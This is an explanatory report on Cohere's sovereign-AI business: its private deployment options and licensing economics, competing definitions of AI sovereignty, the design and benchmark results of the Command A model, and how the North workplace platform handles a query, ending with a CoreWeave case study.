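# Cohere's sovereign AI strategy, the North platform and Command A+

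## What Cohere sells and what sovereign AI means

Cohere is a Canadian company that develops large language models and sells them to businesses and governments. Aidan Gomez, Nick Frosst and Ivan Zhang founded it in Toronto in 2019, and Gomez is its chief executive. It has no mass consumer product like ChatGPT and concentrates on licensing models and software that customers run in their own data centres or in cloud accounts they control. Cohere markets this arrangement as "sovereign AI". Governments, chipmakers and cloud companies use the same term for different arrangements, so its meanings need to be separated before anyone can judge whether Cohere delivers sovereign AI.

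A language model is in practice a very large file of numbers, called weights, which are adjusted repeatedly during training until the model predicts text well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable chips can run the model, and everyone else has to send their questions to someone who can. Running a finished model is called inference. It takes computing time for every token (a word or piece of a word) that the model reads or writes, so its cost grows with use, while the developer pays for training before the first customer arrives.

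The weights contain nothing about a particular bank's lending rules or a ministry's case files. Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, supplies this information without retraining the model. Software splits the organisation's documents into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an employee asks a question, the software converts the question in the same way, finds the closest passages, sorts them by relevance and passes the best ones to the model along with the question. The model writes its answer from those passages and can cite them. Cohere sells Embed to make the lists of numbers, Rerank to sort the passages and the Command family of models to write the answer.

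An agent is a model that can choose a tool, such as a search, a database query or an email program, read the result and choose again until it has finished the task. An agent that checks invoices against contracts needs access to both, and perhaps permission to write to the supplier. RAG and agents pass a large part of an organisation's internal records to the model, which is the main reason cautious customers care where the model runs.

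### From a metered interface to software on site

Gomez was an intern at Google when he and seven others wrote *Attention Is All You Need*, the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Frosst had worked in Google's research group in Toronto. The company's first commercial product was an API, which lets a customer's program send text over the internet to a model on someone else's computers and get text back. Cohere opened it to the public in 2021 and charged by use.

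The interface had a drawback for the customers Cohere most wanted, because their data had to leave their own environment. An older Cohere page about hosting options listed this as a limitation and recommended the hosted service for experiments, for small and medium-sized businesses and for data that is not sensitive. That rules out much of what a bank or a defence ministry would want to do with a language model.

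Cohere moved towards those customers in stages. By 2024 Amazon, Oracle and Microsoft offered its models in their clouds, where many large companies already kept their data. In March 2024 Cohere released Command R, a model built for RAG and tool calling, and published the weights for non-commercial research. Businesses still needed a contract to use it commercially. In July Cohere raised $500 million at a valuation of $5.5 billion and agreed with the Japanese technology group Fujitsu to develop a Japanese-language model that companies could run in private environments. In December the Canadian government committed up to C$240 million to help Cohere obtain computing capacity. By then Cohere had most of the parts of its later strategy but still sold them largely as separate components. North, the workplace platform that combines them, followed in 2025.

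### Four ways to run a Cohere model

The company's technical documentation, Cohere's *Deployment Options*, sets out four arrangements. They differ in who holds the data, the weights and the hardware.

| Option | Hardware | Weights | Customer's data | Who runs the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Platform | Cohere's infrastructure | With Cohere | Goes to Cohere | Cohere |
| Cloud AI services | The cloud provider's | On the cloud provider's machines | Goes to the cloud provider's service | The cloud provider |
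| Private cloud | The cloud provider's, rented by the customer | In the customer's cloud account | Stays in that account | The customer |
| On-premises | The customer's own | On the customer's servers | Stays on the customer's premises | The customer |

Cohere does not operate its own data centres, according to eNCA's *Europe risks 'total irrelevance' without sovereign tech* (2026), a copy of an AFP news report. "Cohere's infrastructure" in the top row therefore relies on someone else's buildings and machines.

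With a cloud AI service, such as Amazon Bedrock or Oracle's generative AI service, the customer deals mainly with a cloud company it may already trust. It reaches the model through an API and has no copy of the weights to take elsewhere. With the private cloud option, which may use the same Amazon data centre, the customer rents only computing capacity in an isolated section of the cloud and installs Cohere's software there itself. Cohere says this option gives the customer tighter control but requires more management work.

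Cohere's *Private Deployment Overview* outlines that work. The customer provides the GPUs (the specialised processors that run the models), checks that the hardware and drivers are compatible, and installs the prerequisites, usually including Kubernetes, a system for managing software across many machines. Cohere supplies a container, which packages the model with software for handling requests, API endpoints and a framework for fine-tuning (further training on the customer's own examples). On its sales page *Private deployments*, Cohere promises to send all components once the customer has signed, and puts the usual setup time at less than a day. That can only refer to installing the software, because buying servers and getting a security department to approve them takes far longer in most large organisations.

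On-premises installations can also be air-gapped, meaning that no network connects the machines to the outside. This gives the customer the most control. Gomez told Nolan (2026), in *Renting AI from foreign providers is a national security risk*, that Cohere cannot remotely access such systems or revoke service. Cohere concedes that a private cloud gives "similar yet somewhat less rigorous" protection, which is reasonable because the cloud provider still owns the machines and can in principle switch them off.

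Under an ordinary commercial licence, a customer's right to use a model ends with the licence term, even if the copy of the weights on its servers still works. A disconnected installation protects a hospital against a sudden shutdown, but it doesn't give the hospital a permanent right to run the model, and the hospital gets improvements only if Cohere keeps supplying them. In May 2026, Cohere released Command A+ under an open licence, which removed the time limit on use for that model only.

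Cohere now also offers Model Vault, an option between its hosted platform and private deployment. IDC's *Cohere Launches Model Vault for Private Inference and Regulated Workloads* (2026) describes it as a single-tenant platform, meaning each customer has an environment isolated from other customers. Cohere manages the service, so customers don't have to run it themselves but still depend on Cohere.

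### Who pays for the computing

Private deployment also changes how Cohere makes money. On its hosted platform, the company charges per token and must keep enough computing capacity ready to meet customer demand. In a private deployment, the customer buys a licence, often for several years, and supplies the computing capacity. Sacra's *Cohere Private Deployments Shift Capex*, an analysis by a firm that researches private companies, compares Cohere under this arrangement to an enterprise software vendor, because it sells the model and the software around it without carrying GPUs on its balance sheet.

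To illustrate the effect, suppose a customer's use of a model requires $1.0 million of computing a year, and Cohere spends $0.2 million a year on support under either arrangement. All the numbers in this example are assumptions chosen for easy arithmetic, not Cohere prices.

| Assumed figures, per year | Hosted by Cohere | Run by the customer |
|---|---|---|
| Customer pays Cohere | $2.0 million | $1.0 million |
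| Customer pays for computing directly | $0 | $1.0 million |
| Cohere pays for computing | $1.0 million | $0 |
| Cohere pays for support | $0.2 million | $0.2 million |
| Cohere's gross profit | $0.8 million | $0.8 million |
| Cohere's gross margin | 40% | 80% |

The customer spends $2.0 million either way, and Cohere earns the same $0.8 million in gross profit. Its gross margin (gross profit divided by revenue) doubles only because its revenue halves and its costs fall by the same amount. A high margin on private deployments is therefore weaker evidence of a good business than it seems, while comparing Cohere's revenue with that of a company that hosts its own models can make Cohere's business look weaker than it is.

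The licence benefits Cohere mainly by reducing the capital it needs and the risk it carries. If Cohere bought three years of that computing in advance, it would need $3.0 million before sending the first invoice. Under the licence it needs none of that money. If the customer's use then fell by half, hosted revenue would drop to $1.0 million while the servers Cohere bought would still cost $1.0 million a year, so after support Cohere would lose $0.2 million. Under the licence it would still make $0.8 million, and the customer would own the idle machines.

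The same contract limits what Cohere earns when use grows. If use and computing both double, the hosted service brings in $4.0 million and leaves $1.8 million after costs, while the licence leaves $0.8 million until the parties negotiate a new one. The example also understates the relative cost of private deployment in two ways. A host can share one pool of GPUs among many customers whose busy hours differ, so it may need less hardware in total than those customers would need separately. Engineering support for software in a hundred data centres also probably costs more than support for one. Customers that choose private deployment are often paying extra for control.

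Gross margin excludes the cost of training new models, which Cohere bears no matter how its customers run them. This is why Cohere still needed outside money for computing at the end of 2024, even though its margins on sales were like those of a software vendor.

Private deployments bring in about 85% of Cohere's revenue, according to an often-repeated outside estimate from Sacra's *Cohere Multi Cloud Independence*. Cohere does not seem to have published a firmer figure. The estimate covers private clouds as well as on-premises installations, so it does not mean that 85% of revenue comes from customers with their own hardware, let alone from air-gapped sites.

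### Six questions inside one term

Cohere did not invent sovereignty as a sales argument. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava et al., 2026) traces its spread to Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who told an audience in Paris in November 2023 that every country needed to build its own sovereign AI. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this view, since most countries would build their AI with Nvidia chips.

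Buyers have only a vague idea of what sovereign AI means. In *The state of sovereign AI adoption*, a study that Cohere paid for, Lava and Law (2026) of the analyst firm IDC surveyed 508 people with a say in AI purchases at large organisations in Canada, the United States, Britain and Germany. Asked to describe sovereign AI in their own words, 52% mentioned local or national control, 35% digital independence and 27% less reliance on foreign suppliers. One in three had difficulty describing it at all, although IDC had screened the respondents for familiarity with AI. This confusion is plausible, even though Cohere sells sovereign AI and has an interest in finding that executives need to learn more about it.

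Cohere defines sovereign AI in two ways. Its *Sovereign AI in Germany* (December 2026) uses the IDC study's wording, which is an organisation's freedom to choose and control how it develops, deploys, operates and governs its AI systems, including the underlying technology. Gomez (2026) is more specific in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders' choice* and proposes three tests. The customer should control the model, including adapting it and deciding when to update it. The customer should also control its data, on infrastructure inside the country that no third party can reach remotely. Finally, the customer should be able to move the same system to other machines and keep it running if an outside service shuts down.

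The Canadian government uses a different definition. *Digital Sovereignty*, its November 2025 framework for its own computer systems, defines sovereignty as the government's ability to exercise autonomy over its digital infrastructure, data and intellectual property, "regardless of where technologies are developed, hosted, or supported". The government treats this as separate from policies that favour domestic suppliers, and calls complete digital sovereignty impossible. Its definition depends on whether officials can keep their services running and make their own decisions, so being Canadian does not by itself count in Cohere's favour.

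Scholars make a similar distinction. Meinhardt and colleagues define AI sovereignty as a state's capacity to act deliberately and decide independently about AI, within a range of arrangements that all involve some dependence on others. Stanford HAI's *AI Sovereignty's Definitional Dilemma* (2026), an earlier essay from the same institute, separates "harder" sovereignty, in which every component is domestic, from "softer" sovereignty, in which a government keeps some strategic control over the foreign parts. The essay adds that companies usually mean operational control over their own systems. Cohere's definition is closest to this corporate usage. It concerns an organisation's relationship with its supplier, and applies to nations only when the organisation is a state.

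Government policies on AI sovereignty also vary. According to consensusdrift's *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, told governments at a February 2026 summit in India that they could gain sovereign capability by adopting American technology. Huynh (2026), in *Which 'AI Sovereignty' Are You Buying?*, contrasts the European Union, which proposes to keep foreign cloud providers away from sensitive work, with Malaysia, which hosts both Amazon and Alibaba so that it always has an alternative.

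Much of this disagreement becomes manageable once the single word gives way to six separate questions:

1. Where does the data sit?
2. Who operates the system?
3. Whose courts can compel the supplier?
4. Who owns the supplier?
5. Can the customer keep and change the model?
6. Who makes the chips?

Gomez's three tests cover data, operation and control of the model thoroughly, but cover courts, the supplier's ownership and chips much less fully. On these last three points, either a private deployment of Cohere's software helps the customer least or the answer depends on who the customer is. For example, Cohere is a domestic supplier to a ministry in Ottawa but a foreign one to a ministry in Paris.

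The European Commission has turned a similar list into a procurement tool. Its *Cloud Sovereignty Framework Implementation guidance* grew out of a tender for cloud services for the EU's institutions and divides sovereignty into eight objectives. Six correspond roughly to the questions above, and the other two concern security and environmental sustainability. The Commission assigns a level for each objective, from 0, where non-EU parties have exclusive control, to 4, where everything critical is under EU control.

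The location of data is the easiest thing to promise and to check, which may be why so much "sovereign" marketing starts there. But storing data on a server in Frankfurt doesn't protect it from a foreign company that can log in to that server, and Gomez makes the same point about regional data centres. The Commission therefore asks where the data is stored, who holds the encryption keys, and whether the customer can see who has had access to its data. In the survey by Lava and Law, 76% of respondents put leaks or privacy breaches among their top three concerns about AI tools, compared with 32% for data leaving their country.

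Who operates the system matters because the operator can install updates, read logs and turn it off. Private deployment gives the customer this control, but the customer then needs staff who can use it. The Government of Canada admits that it has limited internal capacity to design, manage and secure complex systems, and that this shortage makes it more reliant on outside providers. An agency that installs Cohere's software on its own servers but depends on Cohere's engineers to keep it running has gained only part of this control.

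Whether a foreign court can obtain a customer's data from a supplier depends on whether the court's country has legal authority over the supplier and whether the supplier has any data to hand over. American law can require a company to produce data it controls even when the data is stored abroad. Cohere's *Private deployments* states that the company has "zero access" to the data its customers process, which would leave it with nothing to hand over. That may not be true of a cloud provider that hosts the private installation. The Government of Canada warns that neither using a Canadian supplier nor storing data in Canada guarantees that the data is beyond the reach of foreign courts, though it found no documented case of a foreign government seeking Canadian enterprises' data from their suppliers. Cohere's 2026 merger with the German company Aleph Alpha made it harder to determine which countries'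 laws apply to Cohere itself.

Ownership is a separate issue that affects the future more than today's data. Owners decide which products to continue, where to put staff and whether to sell the company. The Commission therefore looks at a supplier's sources of finance and the likelihood of a takeover. A proposed EU law would define sovereignty by EU ownership and control, a test nobody has tried yet, as Stan (2026) points out in *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada*. Cohere would have to explain its shareholders as well as its headquarters, because its investors in 2023 included three American companies, Nvidia, Oracle and Salesforce.

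How freely a customer can keep and change a model depends on whether it has the weights and what the licence allows. With the weights, it can fine-tune the model on its own language or files and keep a version that works rather than accept a worse update. Meinhardt and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's proprietary models, which customers can adapt only within the limits OpenAI sets. They also distinguish open-weight models, which anyone can run and modify, from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. Without the data and code, a customer can adjust a model but cannot fully check how it was made or rebuild it from scratch.

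No supplier's claim to sovereignty holds for chips. Meinhardt and colleagues examined a range of smaller companies selling sovereign AI, including Cohere, and found that all of them had notable foreign dependencies, whether on Nvidia's designs, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, American clouds or other people's models. Their institute has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, but the brief also criticizes those companies' offerings, so there is little reason to suspect that the funding produced the finding. Gomez told Nolan that countries will have to find partners for the layers of technology they cannot supply themselves.

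This weakness would count heavily under the European Commission's rules, because a supplier's overall level is the lowest it reaches on any objective. A supplier with seven results at level 4 and one at level 2 is rated level 2. A separate weighted score only ranks bidders that have met the minimum, which the Commission set at level 2 for its own tender. After that tender, the Commission concluded that level 4 was of no practical use for the time being because Europe depends on foreign chips and hardware, and suggested relaxing it.

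## 2025: Command A and the North platform

Cohere can reduce the number of chips its customers have to buy, though it can't end their dependence on foreign ones. In March 2025 it released Command A, a language model sized to run on two GPUs. Cohere's announcement, *Introducing Command A* (2025), compares this with as many as 32 GPUs for other models. In August it put North, its workplace platform, on general sale.

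Command A is a dense model, so it uses all 111 billion of its weights to process every token. It can handle 256,000 tokens at once, very roughly 190,000 English words, and Cohere trained it for 23 languages. Anyone could download the weights for non-commercial use under terms set by Cohere Labs, the company's research arm. Businesses needed a contract, as they had with Command R a year earlier.

Command A's 111 billion weights need 222 gigabytes of memory at 16 bits each, but two of Nvidia's 80-gigabyte H100 GPUs hold only 160. Running the model on two GPUs therefore requires quantization, which compresses the weights by storing each one in fewer bits, in this case 8 or fewer. At 8 bits, the weights take up 111 gigabytes and leave 49 for everything else.

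Most of that remainder goes to the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for each token so the model doesn't have to compute them again. In an ordinary transformer, every layer can use the whole text, so the cache grows in every layer as a document gets longer. In Command A, three of every four layers use only the latest 4,096 tokens, as Gülen (2025) reported in *Cohere’s 111B-parameter AI model can run on just two GPUs*. Every fourth layer can still use the whole text, so a definition on page 3 of a contract can affect an answer about page 200.

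For a 128,000-token document, four ordinary layers store 4 × 128,000 = 512,000 cache entries. Four of Command A's layers store 3 × 4,096 + 128,000, about 140,000 entries, or 27% as many. For an 8,000-token document they store 63% as many, so the design helps most with long documents. According to Cohere's technical report, *Command A* (2025), the model's cache was 75% of the size of the cache for Llama 3.3 70B, a smaller model from Meta, at 8,000 tokens and 33% at 128,000.

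Restricting most layers to a limited part of the text does not seem to have reduced accuracy much. On RULER, a set of tests that require finding and combining facts in long texts, Command A scored 97.2 with 4,000 tokens, 90.0 with 128,000 and 84.6 with 256,000. Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, fell to 48.1 at 128,000 tokens. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro declined less than either and scored 91.6 at 256,000.

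### One model from six specialists

After initial training on general text, Cohere developed Command A's skills in parallel. It trained one model to follow instructions, then made six copies and trained each as a specialist in code, safety, RAG, mathematics, multilingual work or long documents. It averaged the six into a single model, used methods that reward better answers to train six new specialists from it, and averaged those too.

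The merged model is a weighted average of the six specialists. If θ₁ to θ₆ are the specialists' weights, the merged model's weights are s₁θ₁ + s₂θ₂ + … + s₆θ₆, where the shares s₁ to s₆ add up to 1. For example, if a weight is 0.20 in the code specialist and 0.10 in the RAG specialist, merging just those two in equal shares sets it to 0.15. Cohere's researchers searched for good shares by trial and error, usually raising a specialist's share when the merged model did badly in its subject. They tried more complicated formulas and found no significant improvement.

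Averaging the specialist models produced a usable model because the specialists stayed similar. All six started from the same model, and each also trained on a little material from the other subjects, because even small differences in how two specialists formatted their answers could damage the merged model. Cohere concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than how good each one was. Merging took little computing, but testing each candidate took a great deal because the company tracked about 500 measures.

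The merged model scored on average 1.8% below the specialists, with the largest drop in code. The code specialist translated 64.6% of a set of test programs into working Python from COBOL, an old language that many banks still use, while the finished Command A translated 55.7%. But the finished model was better than the specialist at editing existing code in several languages, scoring 14.7% against 8.9% on a public test.

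Cohere followed the second merge with a "polishing" phase, in which it trained the model on answers that people or a scoring model had rated above others. In blind comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-4o, judged by people, this raised Command A's win rate (counting a tie as half a win) from 43.2% to 50.4% on general questions, from 41.4% to 51.4% on reasoning and from 30.0% to 46.8% on code.

Merging also reduced the hardware needed. A system that kept all six specialist models loaded and sent each question to the right one would have needed twelve GPUs, two for each model.

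### Cohere's tests of Command A

Public benchmarks are a poor measure of whether a model can summarise a meeting or answer a question about parental leave, so Cohere built its own. One set had 22 writing tasks, such as summaries, data extraction and lists of frequently asked questions. Software checked mechanical requirements such as word counts, and a panel of language models judged tone and quality. For RAG, Cohere used questions about workplace policies and technical documents, with reference answers written by people. Some questions had no answer in the documents, and a good model should decline to answer them.

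| Model | Writing tasks passed | RAG correctness (1 to 5) | Correct on answerable questions | Correct on unanswerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 94.2% | 4.73 | 96% | 91% |
| Command R+ (August 2024) | 87.4% | 4.25 | 78% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.2% | 4.72 | 89% | 92% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81.3% | 4.58 | 93% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 79.1% | 4.66 | 94% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.2% | 4.61 | 95% | 87% |

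Command A beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o on the writing tasks, but so did Command R+ (second row), Cohere's model from the previous year, which was well behind both on RAG correctness. So Cohere's writing tasks probably suited the habits it trains into its models. On RAG, Command A leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by a hundredth of a point on a five-point scale, which is effectively a tie. Command A also mishandled about one in eleven of the questions that the documents could not answer (last column), which matters a good deal to a bank or a hospital.

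Public tests of agents were less favourable. TauBench simulates a customer service agent that looks up and changes records, for instance to process a return. Command A completed 60.0% of the retail tasks on a single attempt, about the same as GPT-4o's 60.6% and below Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 69.2%. Its chance of completing the same task four times out of four was 40.4%, slightly better than GPT-4o's 37.7% but probably too low for a company to let it issue refunds unsupervised. Command A scored 25.5% on the part of another public test that requires a long series of tool calls, compared with 47.6% for GPT-4o.

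Cohere also translated TauBench, and the results showed that Command A did not work equally well as an agent in all 23 languages it supports. This matters to customers who want AI in their own language. On the retail tasks, Command A scored 60.0% in English, 36.5% in French, 28.5% in Arabic, 24.4% in Japanese and 22.0% in Korean. GPT-4o's scores showed a similar drop but were slightly higher than Command A's in all four languages other than English. Results on the airline tasks were more mixed, with a higher score in French than in English.

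In Cohere's human evaluation, about 65 trained annotators compared answers to some 800 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer. Command A scored about the same as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 and well ahead of Meta's models. It lost to GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released as a preview shortly before, winning only 30.7% of the reasoning comparisons. The scores compare Command A only with models of early 2025, all of which have since had several successors. At that time, it was roughly as good as widely used hosted models at office tasks, and a customer could run it on a single small server.

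Customers can control some of the model's safety behaviour through instructions at the start of a conversation. These select a "contextual" mode, in which the model can discuss sensitive subjects factually, or a "strict" mode, in which it avoids them. Cohere also tested the model without these instructions, as someone who downloads the weights might run it. An automated judge rated 70.4% of its answers to provocative prompts as safe, compared with 80.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 65.6% for GPT-4o.

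### Four models to host

Cohere merged six specialist models into one in March, then went back to releasing separate models over the summer. Command A Vision, which reads images such as charts and scanned pages, came out on 31 July 2025. Command A Reasoning, for agents working through harder problems in several steps, followed on 21 August, and Command A Translate on 28 August.

A customer of Cohere's hosted service can select a new model from a menu, but a customer running its own hardware has to install and test each model and find GPUs for it. In Cohere's Kubernetes instructions, the customer specifies a container image and a number of GPUs for each model. If all four models in the family needed two GPUs each, as Command A did, an organisation would need eight to keep them all available at once. It could use fewer by loading models only when needed, but employees would have to wait while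 roughly a hundred gigabytes moved into memory.

In September 2025, AMD announced that Command A, Command A Vision, Command A Translate and North could run on its GPUs. This gave customers a second chip supplier, though it was also American. The models remained separate until May 2026, when Cohere combined vision, reasoning, translation and agent work in Command A+.

### What North consisted of

Command A takes in text and produces text. A company using it still has to connect it to its files, control who can see what, and give employees an interface. North was Cohere's attempt to sell all of that as one product. Cohere offered the platform to a small group of customers, including the Royal Bank of Canada, from 9 January 2025, and to everyone from 6 August.

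In an interview with Asplund, *Product manager at Cohere on enterprise AI search infrastructure and deep research*, a Cohere product manager who works on North compared it to ChatGPT Enterprise and to Glean, a workplace search product. When North launched in January, TechTarget's *Cohere makes enterprise play with AI workspace platform* concluded that Cohere would succeed only if it could clearly define what the platform does. This was a fair concern, because North overlaps with search engines, chatbots, office assistants and automation software.

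Employees mainly see North as a chat window. According to Cohere's *Introducing North* (2025), which announced the general release, they can ask questions about internal documents or the web, draft reports in the company's style, and fill a table with information from hundreds of files at once. BetaKit's *Cohere pitches security and productivity with general release of North* describes how users can also create agents for recurring jobs by writing instructions in ordinary language. A personnel department might build an agent to handle new employees' paperwork and share it with selected colleagues.

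North uses Compass, Cohere's search system, which extracts text and other content from PDFs, slides, spreadsheets and images. Compass also maintains the index, so the customer doesn't have to run a separate database for it. It relies on the Embed and Rerank models, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cohere introduces AI large language model-powered North productivity platform* (2025). The product manager told Asplund that getting answers from internal documents right was the team's main priority and "very hard to do", because each large customer has many sources of its own and needs separate adjustments and tests.

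Connectors link North to other systems. At general release, they covered Gmail, Outlook, Slack, Salesforce, SharePoint, the project tracker Linear and network file storage. To connect other systems, such as a bank's own loan software, the customer can write a small program that follows the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for giving AI models access to tools.

North uses the customer's existing system for managing accounts, and administrators decide who can use which agents, tools and data sources. "Autonomy policies" limit what an agent can do without a person's approval. Answers include citations and the model's reasoning so that employees can check them. Citations make checking quicker, but someone still has to open the cited document and see whether it supports the answer.

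### Following one question through North

Suppose an employee in purchasing asks North whether the company can end its contract with a supplier, Norvik, early and what that would cost. The company runs North on its own servers. Cohere documents the components separately, and their running order can vary, but the question would take roughly this path.

Compass has to index the company's contracts in advance. The contracts and the index all stay on the company's servers.

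The employee signs in with her normal work account. If the company runs its own identity system, nothing leaves the network at this point. Many companies rent that system from a cloud provider, which would then have a record of her sign-in but not of her questions.

North next checks what she may use. Cohere's product page, *Compass points the way to useful business insights*, promises access controls by role and security for individual documents, so a contract that only the legal department may read should not appear in her results. This check can run entirely inside the network, but it depends on the company having set its file permissions correctly. If somebody shared a folder of contracts with the entire staff by mistake, North will make its contents much easier to find.

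Compass then fetches the passages that match most closely from those she is allowed to see, perhaps fifty from several contracts. Many will mention termination but won't be useful because, for example, they come from a different supplier's agreement. Rerank moves those down the list. Embed and Rerank run on the company's machines, so no text has to leave them.

The Norvik contract sets the exit fee as a percentage of outstanding orders but doesn't state their total, so the language model calls a tool that looks it up in the purchasing system. *North MCP Python SDK* (2025), Cohere's documentation for developers who build such tools, shows that North can send the request with a secret that proves it comes from North, the employee's identity, and access tokens, which are temporary credentials for services she has connected. The purchasing system can then apply her permissions instead of those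 of an automated account with unrestricted access.

In the documentation's sample output, a single request carries tokens for both Google and Slack, so a badly written tool that needs only one of them could expose the other. Cohere also warns developers never to turn on the detailed debugging log in live use because it can reveal authentication details. North passes on identities through Cohere's own extension to MCP, so a company that later moves to another platform would have to adapt tools that rely on it, although the extension's code is open and the work should be modest.

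The tool call stays inside the network if the purchasing database is in the company's own data centre. If the orders are in Salesforce, the request goes to Salesforce's servers. Those servers already hold the orders, so the request reveals little new information, but installing North hasn't given the company any sovereignty over that data.

A web search exposes more. The model might look for news about Norvik's finances, because its advice could change if the supplier were insolvent. North uses the search company Tavily for this. The product manager told Asplund that each customer has its own Tavily key and pays Tavily directly, so Cohere doesn't need to handle the searches or the bill. The search terms have to be sent out even though the contract doesn't, and a query that combines Norvik's name with "early termination" would reveal to an outside company something the purchasing department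 would rather keep private.

The language model now receives the question, the selected passages, the order total and any search results, and writes an answer with citations. This step brings together more sensitive text than any other. If the model runs on the company's own GPUs, all of that text stays inside the company. But according to Cohere's current *Model Vault Overview*, North can also use a model in Model Vault, so even a customer that runs North itself may send the prompt and its passages to machines that Cohere manages in the United States, the European Union or Canada. Cohere says it doesn't retain them by default. It also offers an encrypted version, currently only in the United States, in which neither Cohere nor the cloud provider can read them.

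If the employee asks the agent to notify Norvik, the autonomy policy should stop the agent from sending the email until an authorized person approves it. The email then leaves the company like any other.

According to the August announcement, North keeps detailed logs of changes to settings, permissions and resources, and has tools for monitoring performance. The logs would show who gave the purchasing department access to the contracts, but finding out why the employee got a wrong figure would require a record of her question, the passages that Compass found and the tool calls that followed. Those records would contain much of the confidential material, so the company would have to protect them as carefully as the contracts and keep them away from any outside monitoring service.

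### Two GPUs and no internet

Cohere said in August 2025 that North could run on as few as two GPUs. EMARKETER's *Cohere launches private AI platform for sensitive enterprise data* quotes co-founder Nick Frosst as saying, "We can deploy literally on a GPU in a closet." Two GPUs is a plausible minimum, since Command A fits on two, but the figure doesn't show how many people could use the system at once.

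Llama 3.3 70B, whose design is public, needs about 2.7 gigabytes of cache for a request of 8,000 tokens and 43 gigabytes for one of 128,000, if it stores the cache with 16 bits per number. By Cohere's percentages, Command A would need about 2 and 14 gigabytes for the same requests. As a rough estimate, the 49 gigabytes left over on two GPUs would therefore hold 24 of the shorter requests at once, or three of the longer ones. The actual number of requests would be lower, because the software needs some memory and Embed and Rerank also have to run somewhere.

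That could be enough for a department of a few hundred people who ask occasional questions, since few would be waiting for an answer at once. It would not be enough for a bank with tens of thousands of employees, or for many agents working through long files all day. Running on two GPUs was also less unusual than the comparison with 32 suggests, since Llama 3.3 70B has fewer weights and would fit on the same hardware. Command A's advantage over Llama was quality, and Cohere's annotators preferred Command A in about two thirds of comparisons.

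Cohere has claimed since January 2025 that North works in air-gapped sites. Neither launch announcement describes a test, but nothing in the design rules it out, because the models, the index and the interface can all run locally. The difficulty is getting the software into the site. According to Cohere's *Private Deployment*, customers use a licence to download the model containers from an outside registry, which requires opening the firewall to two internet addresses. They can then copy the containers so that the running system needs no outside connection. An air-gapped customer would have to download the containers on a separate machine, inspect them and carry them across, and repeat this for every update.

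North also does less in an air-gapped environment. Web search and the connectors to Gmail, Slack and Salesforce stop working because they need the internet. The employee in the example could still ask about the Norvik contract and the outstanding orders, if both were on local systems, but not about Norvik's finances. A defence ministry would lose little, since its secret files were never stored in online services such as Gmail. A commercial company that keeps many of its records online would find an air-gapped North far less useful than the version in Cohere's demonstrations.

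### The comparison with Microsoft and Google

When Cohere launched North in January, it claimed that the platform was more accurate than Microsoft Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, and Google's Vertex AI Agent Builder, a set of tools for building search systems and agents. Cohere ran the tests itself. The most detailed account of them is in the captions of its announcement, which BigDATAwire reprinted as *Cohere Introduces North, a Secure AI Workspace* (2025).

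One test covered questions in finance, human resources, customer support and IT. An automated method from LlamaIndex, which makes software for RAG, scored each product's answers against reference answers. Cohere counted the percentage of answers that were at least "relevant and correct", and North came first in all four fields. The gap was largest in IT, where Copilot's result was 29% of North's, according to Kowatek's *Cohere just launched ‘North’, its biggest AI bet yet for privacy-focused enterprises*, a repost of a news report.

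The 29% is Copilot's rate of acceptable answers as a share of North's, so the chart shows that North did better on the IT questions but not how often its answers were acceptable. If North answered 90% of the questions acceptably, Copilot answered about 26%. If North answered 50%, Copilot answered about 15%.

In the other test, Cohere used its internal documents and real questions from its employees. All three products did well under automated scoring. When people judged the answers without knowing which product had written them, North kept its score while the other two dropped sharply. Cohere's explanation is that automated scoring may overrate its competitors. But the automated score counted answers that were at least relevant and correct, while the human score counted only those rated "Perfect", so Copilot and Google's tools may have given many answers that were correct but incomplete or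 badly presented. In that case North would still have an advantage, though a smaller one than if its answers were more often correct.

Blind judging makes the second test more convincing than the first, but it can't correct for the choice of documents. Cohere's engineers knew their own files and could set up North to suit them. The published captions also omit the number of questions and how Cohere configured the rival products. The configuration matters particularly for Google's product, because a toolkit's results depend on who builds with it. The tests suggest that North could compete with much larger companies' products on material its makers knew well, but they don't show that it would beat Copilot in a company whose files are already in Microsoft's systems.

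In a test reported in the same announcement, annotators answered questions about company documents in Google Drive, using either North or the ordinary search functions. They were 5.45 times faster with North, a time saving of about 82%, and their answers were about as good. Any competent RAG system would probably save a lot of time compared with opening files one by one, so the result is evidence for the general method more than for North in particular.

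Cohere ran these tests before it released Command A, so the results don't describe the version of North that went on general sale in August. The University of Toronto's *Cohere says Command A model edges out LLM competition in speed* reported in March that Cohere planned to build the model into North. Better models had probably improved North by August, but Microsoft and Google were also updating their products.

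## What customers have done with North

Results from customers would be stronger evidence about North than Cohere's tests on its own files. They also matter for judging Command A+, which Cohere released on 20 May 2026 and described as "born from a year of deploying North with our customers". By then North had been on general sale for nine and a half months, and its earliest customers had used it for up to sixteen months.

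Cohere has published little about what those customers have done with North. In August 2026, its *Customer Stories* listed seven case studies, and only one, on the cloud company CoreWeave, was about North. The other six covered companies, such as the note-taking service Notion, that had built Cohere's models into their own products.

### CoreWeave's support desk

CoreWeave, an American company that rents out GPUs to AI developers, used North to speed up its technical support. According to Cohere's case study (2026), the project began with a two-day visit from Cohere's staff, and about 90 days later North was in broad everyday use. Training CoreWeave's employees took less than a working week.

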